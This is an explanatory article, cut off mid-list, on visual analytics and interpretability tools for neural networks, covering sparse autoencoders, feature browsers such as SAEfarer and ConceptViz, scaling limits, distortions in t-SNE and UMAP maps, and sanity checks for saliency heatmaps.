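# Visual analytics for deep learning: open problems of scale, trust and human inspection

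## What is visual analytics for deep learning, and which problems did it leave open?

Visual analytics for deep learning is the study of neural networks through interactive pictures backed by computation. A deep neural network is a program built from many layers of simple arithmetic units. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strength of each connection between units (its weight), so nobody can tell why the program labels one photograph a cat and another a dog just by reading it. People in this field show a network's data, internal numbers and outputs on a screen, then sort, filter and probe the display until they can explain part of the network's behaviour or find a fault to repair.

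Visual analytics is broader than its use on neural networks. La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, define it as "the science of analytical reasoning supported by interactive visual interfaces". Interactivity distinguishes it from the static figures that machine learning papers have long used to show what a network has learned. A visual analytics system lets the reader change what the figure shows, and some systems also let the reader change the input or the network itself.

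Drawings of neural networks go back at least to 1992. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus published a way to trace an image classifier's internal numbers back to the pixels behind them. In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) wrote what they believed was the first comprehensive survey of this work. They found four reasons for drawing a network: to understand it, to debug it, to choose between trained versions, and to teach how networks work.

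### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Each unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the resulting number, called its activation. With text, the software first splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer then produces a list of activations for each token. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses a news classifier in which that list has 768 entries.

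The entries are easy to record but hard to interpret, because a single unit usually becomes active for several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Researchers therefore look for features instead, which are directions in a network's activations that they take to stand for one concept or pattern. In the news classifier, a feature is a particular mixture of the 768 numbers.

The usual tool for finding features is now the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, give the standard form. If x is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder computes

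z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The two W's are tables of weights, the two b's are constant offsets, and f is a non-linear function, typically one that sets negative numbers to zero. The list z holds the strength of each feature for this token, and x̂ is an approximation of x computed from those strengths. Training adjusts the weights and offsets until x̂ is close to x.

z is longer than x, the reverse of ordinary compression. This is useful because of the sparsity rule, which requires almost every entry of z to be zero. Engineers enforce the rule by penalising the total size of the entries or by capping how many can be nonzero. Kerrigan and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features and a cap of eight, so it represents each token's 768 activations as a sum of at most eight directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. The hope is that with so few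 directions active at once, each will represent one recognisable thing.

A learned feature often matches a single recognizable concept, but nothing guarantees it. Training uses no labels, so a person or another program has to work out what each feature represents. Some features are active on several distinct concepts or on no pattern that anyone can see.

### The loop, step by step

Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, a tool for examining a news classifier that sorts articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. An analyst who uses the tool goes through most of the steps that define visual analytics for deep learning.

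1. Run a large set of articles through the classifier and record the activations of one layer for every token.
2. Turn the recording into data. The sparse autoencoder converts activations into features. For each feature, the software collects the articles that activate it and counts the classifier's labels against the true ones. (The table of those counts is a confusion matrix.)
3. Draw it. SAEfarer displays the feature's confusion matrix, a plot of its strength against the classifier's predicted probabilities, and snippets of the articles that activate it most, with a coloured line under each token.
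4. Explore. Nobody will read 6,144 of these pages, so the analyst ranks them. Choosing "Business" as the predicted label and "Sci/Tech" as the true one brings up the features whose articles most often suffer exactly that mistake.
5. Form a hypothesis. The snippets for one feature come from descriptions of sporting events and are full of figures, so perhaps it is a feature for sports statistics.
6. Test the hypothesis by typing in a new sentence and checking whether the feature becomes active where it should.
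7. Change something (the labels, the training data, the network) and go round again.

SAEfarer covers the first six steps, and a pilot with five doctoral students revealed two problems with them. Several students found features with high error rates whose snippets made the classifier's apparent errors look reasonable. They could not tell whether the classifier or the "true" label was wrong, because the tool showed only a few tokens on either side of the active one. The second problem was in the test step. A feature's activation also depends on the rest of the article, so a snippet copied into the test box might not reproduce the activation that made it an example. The sample was small and all five students already knew about sparse autoencoders, but the second problem follows from how the network works and would affect any user.

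A deeper problem arises between steps 6 and 7. The display can show that a feature is active on articles the classifier gets wrong, but not that the feature causes the errors. ConceptViz, which Li and colleagues built for language models, adds a causal check called steering. The user raises or lowers the strength of a feature inside the running model and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. If a feature stands for a concept, strengthening it should bring that concept into the text. Users can also enter their own prompts to see which tokens activate the feature.

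Such checking was rare in the 67 systems for explaining deep networks that La Rosa and colleagues reviewed. They describe visual analytics as three nested activities: exploring, verifying what exploration suggested, and building knowledge from the results. Only six of the systems supported verification as well as exploration. Thirty-seven only let users browse fixed data, twenty let them edit the input, and ten let them alter the model's internals. Much of the published practice therefore ends at about step 5.

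When people do complete the loop, the results can be concrete. Hohman and colleagues describe Blocks, a system that arranges an image classifier's confusion matrix to make patterns in its errors visible. The errors followed a hierarchy of classes, which network designers can build into the architecture. Another system, DeepEyes, identifies filters (the small pattern detectors in an image network) that contribute nothing to the network's decisions, so the designer can remove them. Sometimes the network is best left unchanged. In one project that estimated population from satellite images, researchers used maps to trace the largest errors to an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World, which are all full of buildings but have no registered residents.

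### The main kinds of picture

A heatmap, or saliency map, is an overlay that marks the parts of an input said to have mattered for an output. Some methods compute it from gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others erase parts of the input and measure the effect. Hohman and colleagues mention a debugging tool for self-driving vehicles that shows in real time which regions of the camera image contributed to the network's output. Heatmaps are popular largely because they are quick to read. However, viewers must do most of the explaining themselves because, as La Rosa and colleagues point out, the overlay shows where the important pixels are but not why they matter.

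Synthetic images are used to study what a unit responds to in general. Software repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, applied this method throughout GoogLeNet, a network trained on a large collection of photographs. One reason to use synthetic images even when real photographs are available is that photographs mix the cause of an activation with whatever tends to accompany it. In a comparison labelled "Baseball—or stripes?" in *Feature Visualization*, the photographs that most activate one unit suggest that it detects baseballs, while the synthetic image suggests that stripes alone may be enough.

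A projection is a two- or three-dimensional scatterplot of points that have many more dimensions. Each point might represent one input's activations at some layer, and an algorithm such as t-SNE or UMAP is designed to keep similar points together. Choo and Liu (2018), in *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning*, show the standard demonstration with handwritten digits. Each digit forms a cluster, a classifier is likely to confuse digits whose clusters are neighbours, and a stray "4" among the 9s is probably badly written. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two loses information, and the result depends heavily on the algorithm and its settings. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, warn that UMAP often produces misleading neighbourhoods for sparse autoencoder features.

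Most interpretability work on language models now relies on one kind of visualization, a page of examples that activate a feature. SAEfarer's page for the sports-statistics feature is typical. It shows a column of short texts in which the feature is strongly active, with the active tokens marked. A reader looks for what the texts have in common and names it. By default the page shows the strongest activations, so the name is based on those, and weaker activations may follow a different pattern.

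Heatmaps, synthetic images and activating examples each deal with an input or a single part of the network. Attribution graphs are meant to show how the parts work together. Current graphs show features and their estimated effects on each other and on the output for one prompt. The review by La Rosa and colleagues includes an earlier, related diagram, the "Attribution Graph View" in a system called SUMMIT. It pools activations and the influences between neurons over many inputs to summarise how the network usually behaves, then draws the strongest associations as a flow diagram with bands running from neuron to neuron.

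### Who uses these tools

Hohman and colleagues divided the audience into people who build models, people who apply models that others have built, and non-experts. Builders have the most tools to choose from, although few of the research systems made for them caught on. The best-known exception is TensorBoard, which comes with Google's TensorFlow library and mostly draws line charts of error and accuracy during training. Builders use these charts to check whether the network is learning and whether it has begun to memorise its training examples. Engineers at Facebook used another system, ActiVis, to compare a network's activations across chosen groups of inputs.

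Interpretability researchers, who study how models work, have different needs. Li and colleagues listed their tasks, drawing on the literature and existing tools. A researcher starts with a concept and has to phrase it well, since a word like "interest" may mean a bank rate, a hobby or attention. The researcher then decides which layer's autoencoder captures the concept best, finds the matching features among thousands, reads the examples, tries new inputs, and finally steers the model.

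Domain experts, such as doctors who have to decide whether to act on a model's output, are the least well served. La Rosa and colleagues assigned each of the 67 systems they reviewed to the least expert group that could fully use it. Thirty went to practitioners who adapt existing networks, 27 to specialists who design new ones, and ten to end users with little or no knowledge of deep learning. All ten relied on heatmaps or similar scores for parts of the input, and none showed what the network had learned internally.

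### The open problems of 2018

Hohman and colleagues ended their survey with six research directions. Two, detecting bias and defending networks against doctored inputs, concern particular uses, and a third is a general call for better methods. The other three cover four problems that affect every picture described above.

Visual scalability is the problem of fitting a large network into a display that a person can still read. A diagram with units as dots and connections as lines works for a small network, but as connections are added, the lines cross until they form a tangle that the field calls a hairball. Designers bundle lines, group units or move the busiest ones to the side, and each method frees some space. Projections avoid the lines, but a reader can still use only a limited number of points.

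System scalability concerns the software and computation behind the display. A tool has to handle the best current models without slowing them down or adding to development time, and respond to clicks quickly enough that users don't lose their train of thought. Many tools must run long calculations before they can display anything. A tool with a readable display might still fail to scale if it works only on obsolete networks.

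The third problem is evaluation. Hohman and colleagues distinguished utility, whether a visualisation helps with the task, from usability, whether people can operate it. Visualisation researchers often interviewed experts before building a system, but then commonly demonstrated it with worked examples they chose themselves. Machine learning researchers mostly ran no user studies. Hohman and colleagues also criticised interfaces that crowd many linked views onto one screen, which can overwhelm users.

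The last problem is the gap between human and machine understanding. Some methods produced striking images that viewers could not fully understand. A network need not divide the world into categories that people have words for. Hohman and colleagues noted that researchers who made synthetic images doubted whether a neuron keeps one meaning across different inputs and, if it does, whether an image would portray that meaning accurately. This is the most awkward of the four problems because faster computers and tidier layouts do not help solve it.

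### How other agendas put it

Choo and Liu published their own list of six opportunities in the same year. They were more interested in controlling networks than in interpreting them. They wanted experts to add knowledge to a network through the display, to step in during training instead of waiting days for it to finish, to guide what generative models produce, to make networks robust against doctored inputs, and to train them with fewer examples. They addressed scale in the sixth item, where they called for summaries of architectures with hundreds or thousands of layers.

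Five years later, La Rosa and colleagues treated trust as a separate topic. They called for evaluation methods that measure the quality of the explanation as well as the convenience of the software, and for systems that the public could understand. They also found that visual analytics lagged behind new models. The median time between a model's first publication and the appearance of a visual analytics system to explain it was four years, and two years for transformers, the design behind today's language models.

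The most recent of these agendas, *Visual Analytics Challenges and Trends in the Age of AI* (Bikakis, Chrysanthis and colleagues, 2025), surveys 32 researchers from the community around BigVis, a workshop on the visual exploration of big data. Asked about ten challenges from a 2020 report, 94% agreed that scalability and efficiency are important today, and nobody disagreed. Visual analysis for machine learning came second with 78%. When respondents named the most important challenge in their own words, five chose the use of large language models in visualisation, four chose fairness and trustworthiness, and four chose visualisation for non-experts. Nobody named scalability, and the organisers suggest this may be because nearly everyone had just marked it as important.

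The survey is limited evidence. The organisers invited their own programme committee and the workshop's authors, and the subject was large data sets in general, so a vote for scalability was not necessarily about neural networks. The respondents who mentioned language models also saw them mainly as tools to use. Still, the old engineering worry about scalability remains, alongside a newer one about whether people should believe the results.

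### Scale, trust and human inspection

Sparse autoencoders have changed the scaling problem. In 2018 the difficulty was that individual units meant little on their own. The features that autoencoders produce are easier to interpret, but there are far more of them. Li and colleagues work with Gemma-2-2b, a small language model with 26 layers, and each layer's autoencoder turns 2,304 activations into 16,384 features, for a total of 425,984. Yan and colleagues consider it intractable to explore every feature in such a set, so they use concepts chosen in advance. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still aims for a complete overview and calls for displays that scale to millions of items. It is unclear what a display must leave out at that size and whether the omissions matter.

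Trust is a separate problem, because a picture can be easy to read and still misdescribe the model. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Viewers can't see how faithful an explanation is, only how convincing it looks. If clear pictures persuade people whether or not they are faithful, better design could lead more people to believe inaccurate explanations.

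Reading those 425,984 feature pages at one minute each would take one person about 7,100 hours, or more than three years of 40-hour weeks. The SAEfarer pilot suggests that a minute with a few snippets is often too little to determine what a feature means. This leaves open how much people can inspect, and whether two people looking at the same page would reach the same conclusion.

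## What fails when the model becomes very large?

The 2018 survey listed visual scalability (what a person can read on the screen) and system scalability (what the software can deliver in time) as separate problems, and a tool can have one without the other. Some tools respond instantly but produce a display too cluttered to read, while others have an excellent layout that takes all night to compute.

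The word "scalable" has been used loosely enough to need some care. Richer, Pister and colleagues (2022), in *Scalability in Visualization*, analysed 127 visualisation papers from 1990 to 2020 and found no consistent meaning. They propose writing any claim of scalability as a function:

f : (S; R, A) → E

S is the size of the problem, R is the resources, such as processors and memory, and A is the assumptions, including how much delay or clutter counts as acceptable. E is the effort, which may be computing time or a human measure, such as how long a person takes to finish a task. "Scalable" might then mean that E grows slowly as S grows, that a new system keeps E acceptable at a larger S than the old one did, or merely that the new system does better over the sizes tested.

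Adding processors usually reduces computing time, but it doesn't improve a person's eyesight or working memory. Richer and colleagues therefore want experiments to back claims about human performance, since theory alone can rarely settle them. Following earlier work, they also distinguish graphical scalability, which is limited by the number of pixels, from perceptual scalability, which is limited by how much a person can take in even when there are pixels to spare.

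### Pixels

A 4K monitor has 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, or about 8.3 million. If the parameters (adjustable weights and offsets) of a trillion-parameter model were spread evenly across the screen, each pixel would represent about 120,000 of them. If each pixel showed the average of its parameters as one of the usual 256 shades of grey, roughly 470 of them would have to change from the lowest value on the scale to the highest to shift the shade by one step. An 8K monitor has four times as many pixels, but each would still represent about 30,000 parameters.

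Features are more sensible to draw than individual weights, but a large model has too many to label on one screen. The 425,984 features of Gemma-2-2b get about 19 pixels each, enough for a small dot. Viewers learn very little from an unlabelled dot, and a short label needs perhaps 100 by 20 pixels. About 4,100 such labels would fill the screen, enough for one feature in every hundred. Connections are even harder to draw, because two neighbouring layers with 16,384 features each have 268 million possible links between them, or 32 per pixel.

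The perceptual limit comes sooner, because nobody can take in 4,100 labels at once either.

### Storage and speed

A million tokens is only about ten novels' worth of text. At the usual two bytes per activation, storing all 16,384 feature activations for each token takes about 33 GB for one layer of Gemma-2-2b and about 850 GB for all 26 layers. With 262,144 features, a single layer takes about 524 GB.

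Nearly all of those numbers are zero, because the sparsity rule forces them to be. Software can skip the zeros and store each active feature as a pair, the feature's number and its strength:

full storage = tokens × features × 2 bytes

sparse storage = tokens × active features × (2 bytes + bytes for the feature's number)

The saving depends on how many features are active on a typical token, and this number differs between autoencoders. Suppose it is 100. With 16,384 features, two bytes are enough to identify each one, so a million tokens take 400 MB instead of 33 GB, about 80 times less. With 262,144 features, each identifier usually takes four bytes, so the same tokens take 600 MB instead of 524 GB, nearly 900 times less. A larger set of learned features therefore takes little extra space, provided each token still activates about the same number of them.

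Sparse storage doesn't help with the earlier step of training the autoencoder, because that step needs the model's original activations, few of which are zero. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an engineering post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes this step for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The engineers recorded one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11 kilobytes per token. At the same rate, recording every layer of a 60-layer network would take about 2,000 TB.

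Speed was the other difficulty. At 100 tokens per second, the job would have taken nearly a year. The engineers instead modified an inference server, which is software that runs models for many users. Such servers cut long texts into chunks and process chunks from unrelated texts together to keep the processors busy. The engineers therefore spent much of their effort copying the activations out without stalling the model, then matching each one to its token and text. Goodfire reports 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), so ten such machines finish the job in about six hours.

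These are the company's own figures. The engineers then trained an autoencoder on the recording and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning, but the post gives no measure of how closely the autoencoder reproduces the activations. All of this work must also be done before an analyst can interact with the results, and an analyst who needs a different layer has to wait for another run.

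### Aggregation

Aggregation replaces many items with one mark. Two systems from 2019 are still the clearest examples. Both used GoogLeNet, an image network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million photographs through the network and kept the activations at one random position in each. They used UMAP to project these activations onto a plane, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations within each cell, and generated a synthetic image for each average. In the resulting map of one layer, animal heads shade into fur, then legs, then bare ground, then beaches and water.

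If a cell contains two kinds of activation, the synthetic image made from their average may resemble neither. Carter and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features. Some of their later maps reduce these problems by using smaller cells as the viewer zooms in. The method doesn't link the atlas of one layer to the atlas of the next, so a viewer can't follow how the network builds a concept. Atlases of two slightly different models are also hard to compare, which makes them a poor way to check what a round of training changed.

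*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) aggregates by class and keeps the links between layers. For each photograph, the program records the highest value of every channel (one filter's output across the whole image). Starting with the strongest channel in a layer, it selects channels until they account for 3% of the layer's total. For links, it selects the five channels in the previous layer that contribute most to each channel. Counting these selections over all the photographs in a class gives a graph with a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand links. The program then scores the nodes with a variant of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, and displays only the top few in each layer. The scoring takes about 30 seconds per class.

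One of the important nodes in the graph for "tench", a freshwater fish, detects hands holding a fish. The network had evidently learned to recognise the angler as well as the fish. A heatmap of one photograph might show this too, but a viewer would have to check many heatmaps to know whether it was typical of the class.

Voting discards a lot of information. A channel that always ranks just below the cut-off gets no votes, even if it contributes to every photograph. Channels that suppress others will seldom appear, because the program ranks contributions by their highest value. If the network behaves oddly on one tench photograph in a hundred, the votes from the other 99 hide it. This last loss is the most serious for someone looking for faults, since many faults are rare.

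### Sampling

Every display of activating examples is based on a sample of text. One feature page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the internals of models, uses 24,576 snippets of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. These come from a collection of 627 billion tokens, so the page covers roughly one token in 200,000.

For common patterns that is plenty. For rare ones, a little probability shows the difficulty. If a feature is active on a fraction p of all tokens, the chance that a sample of n tokens misses it completely is about

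e^(−np)

The formula treats tokens as independent, but words on one subject tend to cluster, so it underestimates the chance of an empty page. With 3.1 million tokens, that chance is about 4% for a feature active on one token in a million and 73% for a feature active on one token in ten million. To have a 95% chance of finding the rarer feature at least once, the software would need about 30 million tokens, and one example is rarely enough to name a feature.

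Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 activations, a tenth of their usual number, often gave a good enough atlas. But the choice of photographs also matters, because an atlas can only contain activations that the sampled photographs produce. If the network makes errors on X-rays and the sample contains only holiday pictures, adding more holiday pictures will not reveal the fault.

### Filtering

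The choice of filter can change what a viewer concludes. Carter and colleagues made an atlas for the class "snorkel" by keeping only activations that supported that class more than any other. The atlas shows ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. Fish can be missing because they may support another class more strongly, so a viewer would not learn that they also push the network towards "snorkel". Filtering by the size of the contribution instead brings such activations back.

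SAEfarer, the news-classifier tool, filters features more purposefully when it ranks them by the kind of mistake they accompany. This requires correctly labeled examples, which builders of a four-way news classifier have but builders of a general-purpose chatbot mostly don't. Some designers narrow the problem before designing a visualization. For example, *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) cites a system for image networks with fewer than 100 classes, less than a tenth of ImageNet's number.

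### Projection

Projection instead keeps every item but greatly reduces the number of dimensions. In an atlas, each point represents an activation. ConceptViz, a language-model tool by Li and colleagues, also has a map, but each point represents a short description of a feature. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote each description after seeing texts that strongly activate the feature. A second OpenAI model converts each description into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and UMAP reduces those lists to two dimensions. The software groups the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters depending on the zoom level, names each cluster with keywords, and merges nearby points into hexagons to reduce clutter.

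This map places features with similar labels near each other, whatever they do inside the model. In one worked example, a user looked for features active on the names of superheroes and found three of them in clusters labelled technical, medical and scientific. At least one was active on many unrelated subjects, so its position meant little. Even if the labels were perfect, the projection would still introduce its usual distortions.

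The map is also the slowest part to prepare, as Li and colleagues report that UMAP accounted for most of the computation beforehand. Database queries and drawing stayed responsive in their tests with up to a million features. In Richer and colleagues' terms, this responsiveness concerns a threshold on system effort, the size up to which the tool stays fast enough. It does not establish that a person can make sense of a million points.

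### Search

Search avoids the need for an overview. The analyst describes what they want, and the software returns a handful of matches, however large the model is.

In ConceptViz, the analyst types a concept, and the software compares it with the label of every feature in every layer. To recommend a layer, it counts how many of the best 10, 100 and 1,000 matches come from each layer, ranks the layers on each count and averages the three ranks. This way, a layer can rank well with either a few perfect matches or hundreds of loose ones.

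One worked example starts with the query "plant". GPT-4o suggested a more specific wording about cultivation and agriculture, the results for the fourth layer were good, and the user opened feature 983, labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". A plot on the feature's page compares how strongly each sample text activates the feature with how well the text fits the label. One text, about a factory, activated the feature strongly but fitted the label badly, so the feature was responding at least partly to the word "plant" regardless of its meaning. The label was also partly right, because when the user strengthened the feature in the running model, a story that began in a garden came to include many botanical words.

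Search ought to work this way, using labels to find candidate features and activations to check them. It depends heavily on the labels, since a badly labelled feature may never appear in the results. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a pipeline in which language models both write and score such labels.

Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz on 12 computer science students who all knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and 20 more to explore a topic of their choice. They then rated ten favourable statements about the tool on a five-point scale. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the tool again.

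Those scores show that the students liked the tool. The study did not compare it with anything else, so we don't know whether they would have found the same features just as quickly with an ordinary search box. The published results also don't include how many of them chose a good feature for "negative emotions". The interviews are more informative. Many students said they had come across feature behaviour they weren't looking for, which suggests that combining search with a map allows some chance discoveries.

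Neuronpedia offers search on a much larger scale, covering over 50 million features and other directions from many models, or about six for every pixel on a 4K screen. Users can search by label, as in ConceptViz, or supply a text. Neuronpedia runs the text through the model and returns the features that were most active on it, which users can sort by a particular token. This second kind of search works even when the labels are bad, because it looks up activations directly.

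### Failures nobody thought to look for

Both kinds of search need a query. A hospital that worries its model confuses two drug names can search for the names, or run a prescription through the model and look at what becomes active. But if nobody suspects a fault, the analyst doesn't know what to search for.

In the Activation Atlas article, Carter and colleagues compared the classes "grey whale" and "great white shark" and noticed that one synthetic image on the shark side looked like a baseball. One detector was apparently responding both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried ten such patches from various comparisons, each on 1,000 photographs, and the classification switched to the intended class about 40% of the time.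 They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check whether it was merely covering up the evidence for the original class.

Searching the labels for "shark" probably would not have found this. The detector most strongly supported various balls, with baseball first, so anyone labelling it would probably have named it after those. Running a shark photograph through the network and listing the active detectors could have worked, since "baseball" would have looked odd in the results. The analyst would still have needed to be examining sharks, and to investigate the odd result rather than dismiss it as noise.

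The atlas exposed the problem only after the researchers had narrowed it to two classes, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 499,500 possible pairs. The researchers acknowledge that many comparisons reveal no such problem, that they tested only one network, and that a more systematic method would probably find such patches more effectively. They claim that the atlas revealed the patches before they knew to look for them, which search does badly.

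Software can narrow the set of features to inspect without a query, by putting first those that accompany many errors or whose activations disagree with their labels. But each ranking relies on a guess about what a problem looks like, and a feature with no recorded errors and a label that matches its activations goes to the bottom of the list. This is harder for language models than for image classifiers, because language models have no fixed list of 1,000 answers to compare in pairs.

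### Models of frontier size, and who can open them

The engineering has improved quickly. Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking shows that a company with enough hardware can record and steer a trillion-parameter model. Public tools are following. Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, has released interp-engine, the software that runs the site. His own benchmarks, reported in *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026), show that it processes more than 40 times as much text per second as Transformers, a widely used open-source library, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model. They also show a gain of about sevenfold in a side-by-side run of one inspection method.

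Open weights alone are not much help to people without powerful hardware, since Goodfire had to spread Kimi K2 across eight GPUs just to run it. Neuronpedia partly solves this problem by running models on its own machines. Its *Introduction* describes tools that anyone with a browser can use, along with data on 8.6 million neurons in ten models and more than 36,000 attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another) in 37 models.

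As of 2026, Neuronpedia does not include the best-known commercial models. It lists Google's open Gemma models but not Gemini. Its OpenAI entries are GPT-2 Small, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and a research model called CircuitGPT-Python, with nothing from the GPT-5 or GPT-6 series. It has no Claude models, although several of its featured methods come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) likewise generates attribution graphs for open-weight models.

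With a closed model, an outsider can still use any method that needs only inputs and outputs. For example, deleting one sentence of a prompt at a time and comparing the answers gives a crude heatmap. Features, atlases and steering all need the activations, so an outsider depends on the company to run the analysis and choose which pictures to publish. Companies may also give some researchers private access, which a public list of models would not show.

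The remaining option is to study an open model in place of the closed one. This works for developing methods but gives weaker evidence about the closed model, because an autoencoder learns its features from one network's activations. Feature 983 of a Gemma layer, for example, has no known counterpart in Gemini. Only someone with access to both models could check how far a finding carries over.

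## Can a clear picture show something the model does not do?

A picture made with full access to a model's activations can still be wrong. An explanation can be plausible, meaning it looks reasonable to a person, without being faithful to what the model does. A heatmap that highlights a dog's face is plausible because a person would look there too, but the network may have relied on the lawn. A method that highlights faces in every photograph would produce the same heatmap for any network.

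Projections, heatmaps, synthetic images and activating examples can all seem to show something the model does not do. Often the software works as intended, but viewers read meaning into something in the picture that its designers never meant to preserve.

### Projections and the space between clusters

t-SNE, which dates from 2008, begins by turning distances into probabilities. Let x_i be the list of activations for input i. The probability that i would pick j as its neighbour is

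p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

Here ‖x_i − x_j‖ is the distance between the two points in the full space, and σ_i sets the width of point i's neighbourhood. With n points, the software combines the two directions into one number per pair, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. It then gives each point a position y_i on the page and computes a second set of probabilities from the distances there:

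q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)^(−1) / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)^(−1)

Finally, it moves the points around the page to make this sum as small as possible:

C = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

In words, t-SNE looks for a layout in which close neighbours in the full space are also close neighbours on the page.

The formula barely penalizes errors in long distances. Each pair's term in C is multiplied by p_ij, so a pair with a tiny p_ij hardly affects the total. The exponential is about 2 × 10⁻²² for two points 10σ apart and about 10⁻⁸⁷ for two points 20σ apart, both effectively zero. The arrangement of well-separated clusters therefore depends heavily on where the software initially placed the points.

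Another reason cluster sizes are unreliable is that the software largely cancels differences in density. The user chooses a "perplexity", roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the software adjusts every σ_i until each point has about that many. Points in a tight cluster therefore get a smaller σ than points in a loose one, so a cluster of nearly identical news articles can end up as large as a cluster of vaguely related ones.

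UMAP, introduced in 2018, links each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours and then lays out the resulting graph. Its formula is different but also emphasises near neighbours, so cluster sizes and the distances between clusters are unreliable here too. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), a mathematical study of what the algorithm optimises, warns against overconfidence in UMAP's pictures and advises analysts to confirm by experiment what they find in them.

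Researchers have several measures of how much a projection distorts the data. A common one, trustworthiness, penalises false neighbours:

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σ_i Σ_{j∈U_i} (r(i, j) − k)

U_i contains the points that are among the k nearest to i on the page but not in the full space, and r(i, j) is j's true rank among i's neighbours, so it equals 1 if j is i's nearest neighbour in the full space. A score of 1 means there are no false neighbours. A score just below 1 can make a projection look better than it is. Suppose a map has 100 points, k is 5, and every point has one false neighbour whose true rank is 50. A fifth of the neighbours on the page are badly wrong, but the score is still about 0.90.

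Even a perfect score doesn't show that the distances between clusters are accurate. If each cluster has more than k points, someone could move whole clusters around the page, keeping them well apart, without changing any point's k nearest neighbours or the score.

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 visual analytics papers and sorted the papers' uses of these maps into seven tasks. t-SNE and UMAP suit three of them: finding outliers, clusters and a point's neighbours. The other four are comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters, and how well labelled classes separate. For these, earlier benchmarks and user studies favour principal component analysis (PCA), which plots data along the directions in which it varies most, or multidimensional scaling, which is designed to keep all the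 distances in proportion.

t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, and researchers used both for suitable and unsuitable tasks alike. In 44% of all the papers, the researchers gave no reason for their choice of technique. The pattern persisted when the reviewers left out papers that predate two well-known guides to using the techniques properly. Interviews with 12 practitioners help explain it. Three said they used UMAP because reviewers might object to anything else, and five had trouble choosing a final projection because the results varied so much with the settings.

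However, Jeon and colleagues judged papers mainly by which technique they paired with which task, since almost none reported their settings. A researcher can use an unsuitable map and still be right about the data, so the number of misuses doesn't show how many conclusions were wrong. For example, the standard demonstration with handwritten digits uses the distance between clusters to infer which digits a classifier confuses. That inference may well be right about 4s and 9s, but a confusion matrix would be better evidence.

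The habit seems stronger in visual analytics than elsewhere. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple projections such as PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP. A 2025 survey by Jeon, Lee and colleagues covers 133 papers that address unreliable projections. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, 2020) is a tool that shows how well a t-SNE map preserves distances and neighbourhoods in each region. An analyst without such a tool can check whether two clusters are close by computing the distance between their averages in the full space.

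### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

The simplest heatmap of an image classifier uses the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for a class given image x, the heatmap is

E(x) = ∂S / ∂x

which has one value per pixel. For a model as simple as S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the heatmap is just the two weights, w₁ and w₂, so changing the model changes the heatmap.

Raw gradient maps of photographs look grainy, and researchers have invented several ways to clean them up. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network's non-linear units. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel itself. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM works from the last layer of filters and highlights a coarse region.

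Which of these describe the network, and which merely look good? Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that needs no knowledge of the correct heatmap:

1. Compute a heatmap for a photograph using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until nothing the network learned remains.
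4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

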